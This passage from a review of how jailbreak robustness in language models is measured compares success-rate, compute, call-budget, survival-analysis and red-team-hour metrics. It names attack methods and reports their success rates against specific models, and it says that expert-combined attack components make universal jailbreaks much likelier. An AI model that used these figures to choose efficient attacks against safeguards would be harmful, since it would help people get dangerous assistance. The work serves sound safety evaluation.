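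The test is shorter with a 90% bar because FAR.AI keeps the gap it must detect at ten percentage points. The attacker only has to distinguish a 90% method from a perfect one, and a single failure shows that a method isn't perfect. A test this short lets weaker methods through. With FAR.AI's adjustment and pass mark, a candidate that succeeds on 85% of requests has about a 62% chance of passing the test for 90%. The lower price results from these choices and isn't evidence that reliable jailbreaks are cheaper to find.

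Timm and colleagues reply that the settings change the prices but not the ranking. Grok is always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than both. The number of universal jailbreaks found in each model also supports this order and doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions, but it can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because none were found in either.

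However, the recalculations all use results from the same pool, so they can't show how different attacks would change the ranking. For example, changing the formula's settings would not reveal an adaptive attack that worked on Claude Fable 5 but failed on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

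## The case for success rates at a fixed budget

FAR.AI used a formula to convert success rates into dollar prices. Some researchers would report the success rates directly. They agree that a success rate means little if nobody knows how many tries the attacker had, so they would give every attack the same budget, state what it was, and show how the success rate grows as the budget increases.

### Repairing the measure

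Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers say exactly what they are measuring, check that answering each test request would break the rules, and report the grader's errors separately for each model and type of attack. Testers can then correct for those errors. If *c* is again the share of real successes that the grader passes, and *f* is the share of failures that it passes, the true rate is about (measured rate − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). This correction gives 50% for both of the equally safe systems in the earlier example, which scored 46% and 60%.

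The main practical advantage of a repaired success rate over hours is that other people can repeat the test. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of them from the original paper's text alone, and ran each under its original test conditions. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. The agents took about 28 minutes per attack. Part of the agreement comes from the procedure, because attacks that scored more than ten points below the published rate got another round of fixes, but those that scored too high did not. Even so, nobody could repeat one of AISI's expert tests this closely.

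Automated tests also produce many observations. If an attack succeeds on 100 of 200 requests, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points. The time one expert takes to break a defence gives a far less certain estimate of the average time.

Automated results can still depend on the language model that writes the attack's prompts. In one case, replacing that model with another of similar size raised an attack's average success rate from 27.7% to 49.0%. Testers can at least name the model they used and run it again, but they can't do the same with a red team's experience.

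### Success against computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in basic arithmetic operations. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter (weight) for each token (piece of text) it handles, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion operations to handle 250 tokens. The total includes the operations used by the target, the grader and any model that helps the attacker.

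They let each attack make up to ten attempts per request, and plot the share of requests broken so far against the average computation spent. They summarise each curve in two ways. The first is the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests, treated as infinite if it never does. The second, average efficiency, is meant to show how much success the attacker gains per unit of computation. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which would give an average success rate, but the reported values are per trillion operations, so the calculation must include a step that the formula leaves out.

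The study covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran them on their own hardware, without the filters a company would add to a product. Four were versions of one model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training. The table shows how many trillions of operations per request three kinds of attack needed to reach 50% success on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

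| Stage of training | Attack using the model's internals | Attack rewritten by another model | Ready-made templates | Templates' success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| After learning from example answers | Never reached | Never reached | 52 | 50% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 521 | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |

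The model was hardest to break after the second stage of training, and later stages made it easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks, and that the final stage rewarded correct answers without rewarding careful refusals. Developers normally release the last version, which here took half as much effort to break with templates as the version two stages earlier.

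Safety training also had mixed results. A safety-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, took 16% more computation to break with templates and 43% more with rewritten prompts. But the attack that uses the model's internals reached 50% success on the safety-trained version with 189 trillion operations, whereas it never reached 50% on the original. Against rewritten prompts, the original was more robust than the safety-trained version at low budgets and less robust at high ones, so a test at a single budget could have favoured either. The computation needed to break the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

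Measuring attacker effort in computation can make a model look more robust simply because it is larger. The internals-based attack took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from size, since the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. The largest model was also somewhat more robust, since the attack's success rate within ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%.

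The attacks also used very little compute. The internals-based attack, which used the most of the three, took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or at most three minutes each. Needing 20 times as much compute would hardly deter anyone who had the hardware. The study's compute figures are better evidence about which kinds of training help than about whether an attacker would give up.

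### Success against calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed model, because its developer doesn't publish the necessary details. They add that two attacks can use the same computation while sending very different numbers of prompts to the target, and that sending many prompts can exceed usage limits and get accounts banned. They therefore fix the number of calls, which are answers the attacker obtains from the target model, including refusals and blocked answers.

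They compared 11 published attacks on five models. Four were open models from the Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families, which they ran directly, and the fifth was GPT-4o, which they used through OpenAI's service. The table shows the average success rate of five of the attacks on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, and each attack's rank among the eight that could use all 100 calls.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
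|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6th) | 24.4% (6th) | 55.0% (4th) | 77.2% (3rd) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |

PAIR ranks last of the eight attacks with one call and third with five. Best-of-N, which mostly relies on repeated attempts, overtakes the more elaborate TAP somewhere past 30 calls. A paper that reported only one of these columns could accurately rank either Best-of-N or TAP higher, depending on which column it chose.

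A limit on calls to the target model leaves out the attacker's other computation, so He and colleagues separately count calls to the helper model that writes the attacker's prompts. To break 60% of requests on the smallest Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and about 17 to the helper, while PAIR needed 13 to the target and seven to the helper. An attacker who fears being banned would therefore do better with ReNeLLM, and one short of computing power with PAIR.

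The researchers also tried some of the attacks on three newer closed models, with 20 calls per request. They used a different grader and counted only its top score as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |

Gemini looks the safest of the three models under TAP and the least safe under ReNeLLM. Equal budgets make attacks comparable, but to compare models, testers need several attacks and should probably report the highest success rate against each model. The companies' own filters may have affected these results. In other tests in the same study, a filter blocked between 15% and 40% of the calls to Claude.

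Larger budgets also create more chances for grading errors. At the 2.3% rate of wrong passes that Timm and colleagues measured, a model that refused the same request 100 times would still have a 90% chance of being marked as broken (1 − 0.977^100) if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster on particular requests, which would make the effect smaller. Still, a grader that is accurate enough for one try may be much too lenient for 100, and grading errors could account for part of the rise in a curve like Best-of-N's.

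### Counting tries until a break

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, treats the number of tries before a jailbreak as a survival time. Medical researchers use survival analysis to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. The same method can handle attacks that stop before they succeed.

The usual estimate, Kaplan–Meier, starts with the share of unbroken runs at 1. At each try where any run breaks, it multiplies that share by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of runs that break on that try and *n* is the number still going just before it. Here is an invented example with five runs.

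| Run | Tries made | How it ended | Runs still going | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Broken | 5 | 80% |
| B | 3 | Stopped, unbroken | 4 | 80% |
| C | 5 | Broken | 3 | 53% |
| D | 8 | Broken | 2 | 27% |
| E | 10 | Stopped, unbroken | 1 | 27% |

Run B stops after three tries, perhaps because the provider bans the account. The estimated share of unbroken runs stays at 80%, since nothing broke, but B no longer counts among the runs still going. C is one of the three runs left when it breaks, so the share falls by a third, to 53%. By the tenth try, the estimated chance of a break is 73%. Treating B as if it had held out for all ten tries would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 75%.

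Unfinished runs have an even larger effect on the typical time to break. The three successful runs took five tries on average, but the estimated median is eight tries, the first point at which fewer than half of the runs remain unbroken.

The method assumes that runs which stop early are otherwise like those that continue. If testers give up on the requests that are going badly, the remaining runs will be the easier ones, and the model will look weaker than it is.

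Topol tested three small open models on a laptop, with no added safeguards: Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model received 60 HarmBench requests, each repeated word for word until it succeeded or had failed ten times. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of requests, Llama with 10% and Qwen with 7%. Because every unsuccessful run stopped after ten tries, the estimated share of requests unbroken at that point is one minus the success rate. Plotting that share after each try also shows when the breaks happened. About 26 of Phi-3 Mini's 31 breaks came within the first five tries, so repeating a request it had already refused several times led to few further breaks.

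A median that leaves out unfinished runs can make two models look equally weak when they are not. The study reports a median of two tries for both Phi-3 Mini and Llama, but it seems to count only the requests where the attack succeeded, which for Llama were just six. Across all 60 requests, Phi-3 Mini's median is between six and ten tries and Llama's is more than ten.

The difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be chance. Their low break rates are also uncertain, because the automatic grader disagreed with human labels 17% of the time when Topol checked it on other answers.

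### Predicting larger budgets

Testers can't always make as many attempts as an attacker. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the results of a large budget from a small one. A simple forecast assumes each request's measured success rate will stay the same. If a request fails 100 times out of 100, this forecast puts its chance of success at zero, even though the true chance may be one in 500.

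The researchers instead assume that the chances vary from request to request according to a standard bell- or U-shaped family, the beta distribution. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks in a regular way:

share unbroken after *N* tries ≈ share unbroken after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

*α* depends on how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose an attack breaks 80% of requests within 100 tries and *α* is 0.4. After 1,000 tries, the unbroken share should be 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%, so the attack should have broken about 92%.

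Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small closed one. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average and six at worst, while the simple forecast was off by 12 on average.

The same formula can be solved for the number of tries an attacker would need to reach a chosen success rate. In the invented example, a 95% success rate would take about 3,200 tries per request. In three real cases, the researchers used results from 200 tries per request to predict the number needed for 95%.

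| Attack and target | Predicted tries | Actual tries |
|---|---|---|
| Small random changes to the text, Llama 3.1 8B | 466 | 484 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

These predictions are good, but they are all short-range, because the actual answers were at most two and a half times the number of tries already made.

Longer forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, every request eventually succeeds. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, using plots of success against computation for four types of attack on several families of models. If such a curve levels off at 70%, no budget will reach 95%, whereas Feng and colleagues' formula would give a finite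 budget for reaching it. Two testers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether 95% is achievable.

Wang and colleagues also found that attacks which rewrite prompts in ordinary language generally achieve more per unit of computation than those that find effective text by mathematical optimisation. Misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other kinds of harm. A test that uses only optimisation attacks will therefore overstate how much computation an attacker needs. A test that averages over many kinds of harm will also overstate it if the attacker wants the easiest kind.

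### The cost of inventing an attack

Supporters of effort measures can answer that all these curves leave out the most demanding part of an attack, because the studies start with existing methods and count only the effort of using them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would register as needing no computation. Counting calls also misses the work of writing prompts by hand, as He and colleagues accept, and that work matters a great deal in their own results. On HarmBench, two sets of handwritten templates, each containing at most eight, came second and third among the 11 attacks, with average success rates of 91% and 89%.

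The curves also score each request separately, so an attacker may use a different prompt for each one, whereas Anthropic's bounties asked for one method that worked on eight or ten questions. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak allows for an automated method, which narrows this difference. ReNeLLM broke 99% of JailbreakBench requests on the five earlier models, using fewer than five calls per request on average. If the answers it obtained were detailed enough, which the grader didn't check against an unguarded model, anyone with the program already had a universal jailbreak for those models. The graph counts the calls needed to run the program but leaves out the months researchers spent developing it.

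People may also find attacks that scripts miss. Nasr and colleagues write that human attackers are often the most effective, especially when a defence changes or the system is too complex for current automated methods. That advantage may be shrinking. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker trained by OpenAI substantially outperformed human red-teamers on one set of prompt-injection tests, though the paper warns against concluding that the attacker is better in general.

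Success rates can also be measured with human attackers. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers tried to make two versions of GPT-5 Mini break their instructions, revising their attacks as they went. Extra training cut the workers' success rate from 36% to 12%, even though they made 52 attempts per task instead of 33. Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The test measured both success and effort, but it again concerned separate tasks rather than a reusable method.

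Defenders of success rates can also argue that a full curve of success rate against budget already contains a measure of effort. The curve shows the success rate at a given budget, and it can also be used to find the budget needed for a given success rate, as Feng and colleagues do with tries. Irregular's expected cost per success and FAR.AI's dollar price are other ways of summarising the same kind of data. A tester could also plot hours on the horizontal axis and the share of people who have found a universal jailbreak on the vertical axis.

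Anthropic could have drawn this graph for its first bounty. The line would have stayed at zero because nobody succeeded, but the number of people still working at each point would have shown how many of the 183 participants worked more than 40 hours, which can't be worked out from the total of 4,720 hours.

This reply is right about the form of the measure, but a curve is still expensive to produce because it needs many separate searches. A script can run thousands overnight, but each human search for a universal jailbreak may take days. A developer would need about 24 experts, and up to 960 hours of their time, to estimate to within 20 percentage points the share of experts who would succeed within 40 hours. Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 took over 1,000 hours, so a large company could manage this. It would be harder to find 24 people of similar skill and persuade those who got stuck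 to keep going for the full 40 hours.

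## How much results depend on the attackers and the test rules

Critics of effort measures argue that the number of red-team hours depends as much on the testers as on the safeguards. Supporters accept that testers differ, but think a large crowd or a skilled team can still give a useful estimate. The two sides disagree about how unequal testers are and how much the rules of a test change what they achieve.

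Suppose two companies have equally strong systems, and each recruits 100 people to spend ten hours each looking for a universal jailbreak. Everyone in the first group is weak and finds one per 10,000 hours on average, so the group's 1,000 hours should produce 0.1 universal jailbreaks. The second group has 95 equally weak people and five strong ones, who each find one per 50 hours on average. The five strong people should find one in their combined 50 hours, and the other 95 should add a little under 0.1, for a total of about 1.1.

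Both companies can advertise 1,000 red-team hours, but the second company's test was 11 times as likely to expose a weakness in any given hour. The first company's testers would find nothing about 90% of the time, and the second's about 33%. This difference could also make the stronger system look weaker. If the second company's system were twice as hard for everyone to break, its testers should still find about 0.55 weaknesses on average, more than five times as many as the first company's.

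A company can't easily tell which kind of group it has. Even if both companies recruited at random from a population where 5% were strong testers, 97% of groups would have between one and nine strong testers. The expected number of finds would range from 0.3 to 1.9 across those groups, a sixfold difference due only to luck in recruitment.

### How unequal testers are

Testers vary widely in how much they do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 15% of its participants made about 80% of the attacks, which is roughly 23 times as many per person as the rest made. If the hours in Anthropic's first bounty followed the same pattern, about 27 people worked 140 hours each and the other 156 worked about six each, so almost nobody worked close to the average of 26 hours.

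Differences in skill can be just as large. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. The 217 active teams faced 11 tasks, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected data. Nearly every team solved the easiest task, and about a third solved the hardest. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the hardest one, compared with one of the other 93 teams.

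About half of those 93 teams never tried the hardest task, so part of the gap reflects persistence or spare time. But among the 46 that did try, the success rate was about 2%, compared with 59% for the stronger teams. The split is slightly circular because the hardest task counted towards the ten, but 72 of the 73 teams that solved it had also solved all the others. A company that recruited only from the weaker teams could have concluded that the task was nearly impossible.

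A larger contest produced similar evidence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The researchers think a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They found no clear link between the number of people who attacked a model and the attack success rate, but most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, a range too narrow to show much.

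Contests can't separate skill from time and motivation, and controlled comparisons of novices and experts are scarce. In one of the few, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to fulfil the same forbidden request. The half who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 6 out of 10 or higher counted as experts, and the rest as novices. The experts tended to succeed more often and get more detailed answers, while some novices failed every time.

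This supports the view that skill matters, but it doesn't show how many novice hours equal one expert hour, because the main results are each person's best answer and total score, not the time they took. Participants could stop whenever they liked and received a $15 gift card regardless of their results. The ratings were also subjective, so someone rated 5 may have known as much as someone rated 6.

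Most experts imitated published jailbreaks, while the novices' prompts were more varied. A large group of novices might therefore find an attack that a small team of experts would miss, which is a reasonable argument for running a bounty as well as hiring experts.

AISI's expert took over seven hours to develop one attack, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. That is very likely true, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and developers have little evidence of how long novices would take.

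Descriptions of testers don't help much either. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which sorts past exercises by the participants' expertise, lists Anthropic's first bounty among those that used domain experts. Sharma and colleagues describe a more mixed group that included university professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers. Even an accurate label could mislead, since someone can know a lot about chemistry but little about jailbreaks, or the reverse.

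### Random and expert-built attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the most direct evidence of what expertise adds, because the random and expert-built attacks used the same building blocks, requests and graders. Besides the 1,000 random candidates, Timm and colleagues tested 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled. The red-teamer had to spread them about evenly over the same 23 main types of attack, but could choose which other building blocks to add.

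| Model | Random candidates that were universal | Expert-built candidates that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |

An expert-built candidate was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert-built jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Someone with the red-teamer's judgement would need to try only one or two candidates on average to find a universal one. The leaderboard's dollar prices assume a random search, so they could be far too high for an attacker who knows which building blocks tend to work.

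The two pools revealed similar patterns of weak spots. Timm and colleagues compared the pools' average success rates across ten combinations, pairing each of the two weaker models with each of the five domains. The Spearman correlation was 0.93, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not discover new kinds of weakness.

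Some of that agreement came from the test's design, because the expert used the same 67 building blocks as the random search. Neither pool could reveal a weakness that those blocks don't reach. The result shows that the ranking holds when the skill used to combine known attacks changes, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone invented a new attack.

The size of the gap between the models is less clear than their order. With random candidates, universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common on Grok as on Gemini, but with expert-built ones they were only 1.7 times as common. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, since a share that has reached 77% can't rise much further. The odds, meaning successes divided by failures, were about 3.7 times as high on Grok with random candidates and 3.9 times as high with expert-built ones. A researcher comparing safeguards might therefore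 call the gap stable, although an attacker with the expert's help could break either model almost at once.

The expert's failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative than the random search's failures. On the two weaker models, the expert raised the odds of success by a factor of nearly 50. If the same factor applied to the strong models, 500 expert failures would provide as much evidence as about 24,000 random ones. Nobody can check this, because neither pool produced a universal jailbreak on those models, and two models are too few to extrapolate from with confidence. The expert failures also come from a single red-teamer, who did not tailor the candidates to any particular model.

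### Breaks by outside experts

Anthropic's experience with its two-stage classifiers shows that one group's failure to find a universal jailbreak can be misleading. Bounty participants sent the system 569,000 queries without finding a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. At the pace of later testers on Anthropic's final system, this would be about 5,000 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

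These two results are consistent. Under the usual assumption that jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, 5,000 hours without a find imply that people like the bounty's participants would find at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,700 hours. The bound doesn't apply to people with greater skill or better tools. But anyone who saw only the bounty's result could easily have believed that nobody was likely to break the system soon.

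The footnote gives no hours, so it doesn't show how much faster the experts were. They may have spent a few days or several months, and they may have succeeded more because of their tools than their skill. The final system's better score came from another bounty, so it doesn't show how that system would hold up against the experts who broke the earlier one.

### How the test rules affect the hours

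Even equally skilled testers can produce different figures under different rules. The table compares the rules of three testing programmes and gives each rule's likely effect on the effort needed for a universal jailbreak. AISI's entries on feedback and system knowledge come from its tests of GPT-5.6, and AISI's conditions may differ from one test to the next.

| Rule | Anthropic's bounties | AISI's expert tests | FAR.AI's leaderboard | Effect on measured effort |
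|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Up to $15,000 at first, later up to $25,000–$35,000 | In-house specialists | None, since a script runs the attacks | Higher pay adds total hours, but may attract people who need fewer |
| Pass mark for answers | Half the unguarded model's detail | Accuracy close to an unguarded model's | Compliant, relevant and at least half the rubric's harmful points | A higher mark raises it |
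| Number of requests | All ten, later all eight | Details withheld to prevent misuse | At least 75% of 72 in one domain | Requiring every request raises it |
| Feedback | In the first bounty, which answers had passed, with one resubmission | Immediate sight of the classifiers' labels | None, since attacks are fixed in advance | More feedback lowers it |
| Knowledge of the system | A description of the design | The monitor's reasoning and policy | Ordinary access through the developer's service | More knowledge lowers it |
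| Tools | The testers' own, sometimes including other AI models | The team's own, including automated attacks | 67 building blocks and automatic graders | Better tools lower it |
| Account bans | Testers could continue after blocked queries | Unclear, but developers authorise the tests | Left out of the price | Ignoring bans lowers it |

Pay affects who takes part as well as how long they work. A tester who expects to spend 100 hours for a 10% chance of $15,000 would earn an average of $15 an hour. A skilled professional could probably earn more elsewhere, so a modest prize may attract mainly hobbyists and people who enjoy the challenge. Even a $35,000 prize would bring the average to only $35 an hour, which is not much for a specialist. The smaller the prize, the weaker the evidence that specialists would also fail when testers spend many hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

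The way a prize is divided also affects how hard attackers try. Sharma and colleagues point out that testers could collect their money once an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. In *IH-Challenge*, each worker assigned to a combination of model and task type added $30 to the bounty for that combination, which came to $510 with the usual 17 workers. That may be enough for an afternoon's work on a separate task, but hardly anyone would spend weeks on a universal jailbreak for it.

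The number of requests a method must succeed on can greatly affect whether it passes. Suppose a method gets a good enough answer to any given request 80% of the time. With one try per request, it would succeed on all ten of Anthropic's original questions about 11% of the time and on all eight of the later ones about 17% of the time. It would succeed on at least 54 of FAR.AI's 72 requests almost 90% of the time.

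In practice the difference should be smaller, because a bounty participant can send a prompt repeatedly and submit the best answer, while FAR.AI's script scores each attempt as it is made. The calculation also assumes that requests are equally hard, but their difficulty varied widely in Anthropic's first bounty.

Even a little help can change the results. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving testers practice questions with marking schemes improved their submissions and made testing more efficient. Malicious novices get no such help, so the time testers take under these generous rules arguably underestimates how long a novice would need. But generous rules are better for a developer that wants to find weaknesses before launch, because testers find more per hour.

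Testers also have to decide when to start timing. Bozdemir and colleagues report a median of about 19 minutes from a team's first launch of a task to its first solution. Measured from the opening of the contest, the median was 13.6 hours, because many teams lived in other time zones or were busy when it began. A report that gives only the days between a system's release and its first break has the same problem, because that period can include time when nobody was attacking the system.

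The effects in the table work in opposite directions within each programme. Anthropic's testers had useful feedback but had to get answers to every question. FAR.AI's script had efficient graders but couldn't adapt its attacks. Nobody has measured most of these effects, so there is no sound way to convert 1,000 hours of bounty work into AISI's hours or FAR.AI's dollars.

### Learning during a test

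The evidence on whether testers improve during a test is mixed. The late successes in Anthropic's public challenge suggest they do. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, so the success rate changed little.

Participants may have learned even though the rate stayed steady. Some may have improved while others ran out of ideas, and the organisers introduced new scenarios partway through. People could also watch an attack work on one model and adapt it for the next. The tasks were separate prompt injections, which may reward practice less than searching for a universal jailbreak does.

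An experiment could separate the testers' learning from the strength of the system by varying the order of the tests. Suppose half of the testers attack system A and then system B, taking ten hours and six hours on average. The other half start with B, which takes them 12 hours, and then need five hours for A. Practice halves the time for each system, and B takes 20% longer than A at either stage. If B were the newer system, a company that always tested its newer system second would wrongly conclude that B was easier to break. If testers' times varied as much as they did in the contests, such a study would need many people, which may be why few have been done.

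### AI assistance and older hour counts

AI agents now help people find attacks by suggesting ideas, running them and revising the ones that fail. This makes older hour counts a poor guide to the effort needed today, even for a system that has not changed. Suppose a jailbreak takes about 400 attempts to find. A person who can try ten an hour alone would need 40 hours, but only two hours if they directed agents that can try 200 an hour.

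Red-team hours that produced no universal jailbreak similarly become much weaker evidence of a strong defence when attackers have assistance. The conservative estimate for Anthropic's first bounty ruled out a discovery rate above one per 1,080 hours. If one assisted hour now achieves as much as 20 unassisted hours, the same result rules out only rates above one per 54 assisted hours, which is less than two weeks of full-time work. The factor of 20 is invented, and nobody knows the true one. It probably varies a lot between systems, because an agent that tries many similar ideas is little use against a safeguard that blocks them all.

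Older counts also included some AI assistance, since some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to develop their attacks. But the AI help available in 2024 may not have made much difference. In *Don't Listen To Me*, half of the novices and half of the experts could use ChatGPT to write their prompts, and this made no statistically significant difference to their best results. With 46 people in each group, the study could reliably have detected only a fairly large benefit, so there may have been a modest one.

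Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the person and on the model. In a small user study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), automated suggestions helped people think of attacks they would not otherwise have tried, but those who kept editing the suggestions seemed to do better than those who just collected more. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) studies how an automated attack's success rate changes with the capability gap between the attacking model and its target. If stronger attacking models do better, testers get more done per hour whenever a better model comes out, although the target may improve as well.

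Help from agents could also change the differences between testers. Novices may catch up if agents supply the knowledge they lack, which will make hours more comparable across a crowd, but experts will pull further ahead if agents mainly save time for people who already know what to look for. The study with GPT-3.5 was too small and is now too old to settle this. Either way, a person's hours are no longer enough to describe the search, and testers should also report the agents' queries and computing costs.

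### Comparisons that survive a change of attackers

Critics are right that hour counts from separate programmes are a poor way to compare systems, because the contest results suggest that real testers can differ at least as much as the two invented groups do.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same people attack both systems under the same rules. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names behind aliases that differed for each participant and in effect randomised which model appeared first, so that people could not choose targets by reputation. *IH-Challenge* drew the attackers for both versions of its model from the same pool of workers. These designs can't show how long a different group would take, but they greatly reduce the risk of mistaking a difference between testers for a difference between systems.

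Large differences in rank also seem fairly robust. FAR.AI's two strongest models resisted both pools, and its two weakest failed against both in the same order. But this depends on the attacks being related. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first against one attack and last against another. A ranking deserves more confidence when several unrelated attacks and several groups of people produce it.

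A company could also ask each group of testers to attack a reference system first. Suppose one group takes 100 hours to break the reference system and 400 hours to break a new one, while a stronger group takes 5 hours and 20 hours. The groups' times differ by a factor of 20, but both take four times as long on the new system. Real ratios won't be this steady, as FAR.AI's change from 3.5 to 1.7 shows. The reference system would also have to stay private so that testers couldn't look up ways to break it. Even a rough correction would be better than assuming the two groups are equally skilled.

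Readers can judge a figure only if they know how the testers produced it. A report should give the number of active testers and the spread of their hours, because an average doesn't show whether a few people did most of the work. Where possible, it should describe the testers' experience by citing their past results instead of calling them experts. It should also state each of the rules in the table, when timing began, which AI tools people used and how many queries those tools sent. If someone outside the programme has broken the system, the report should say so next to the headline figure.

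## What effort figures predict about motivated attackers

Red-team hours measure the effort of people a company has hired or invited to attack its model. Developers want to know what those hours imply about malicious strangers, and critics doubt they imply much. A malicious novice may give up long before a professional tester would. But the novice may also copy someone else's jailbreak, switch to a weaker model or wait for a better one.

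### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues describe the most explicit way to turn measured effort into an estimate of risk. They imagine a developer making a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, that its safeguards keep the risk from novices below a chosen threshold. The developer puts the curves described earlier, which show how many harmful requests each red-teamer got answered in a given time, into an "uplift model".

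1. Experts estimate how many novices a year will seriously attempt to cause the harm, how long each will persist, and how likely each is to succeed without the AI model. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.
2. They estimate how much likelier success becomes with an unguarded model, using tests of what the model can do.
3. The developer adds the time needed to get past the safeguards. If a project takes time *t* with an unguarded model, and getting its requests answered despite the safeguards takes time *E*, a person must spend *t* + *E* to have the same chance of success.
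4. The developer averages the chance of success over how long people persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success.
5. It subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

The published formula for the risk without the model contains the unguarded model's success rates, which looks like a misprint.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose 30 novices a year try to build the wooden dinghy described earlier, and each needs two months to find a universal jailbreak.

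| Time the person will spend | People per year | Chance with no model | Chance with an unguarded model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 months | 10 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 6 months | 10 | 15% | 60% | 50% |
| Expected boats per year | | 2 | 11 | 6 |

In this example, an attacker willing to spend six months uses two to find the jailbreak and has four left to work on the boat. Four months with an unguarded model gives a 50% chance of success. The safeguards cut the uplift from nine boats a year to four, a 56% reduction.

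That result depends heavily on how patient people are. If 20 of the 30 gave up after a month and the other ten after three months, the same safeguards would cut the uplift by 91%, from 5.5 boats to 0.5. The red team's measurement would be the same in both cases.

The formula can also overstate how much safeguards help. If the jailbreak took five months to find, the formula would predict one boat a year, fewer than the two that people would build without a model. It assumes they would spend months looking for a jailbreak even when they could build more boats without one. Some people might do that, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

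The next table shows where each input comes from.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured with red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time added by account bans | Partly measured by a separate red team, partly expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model |
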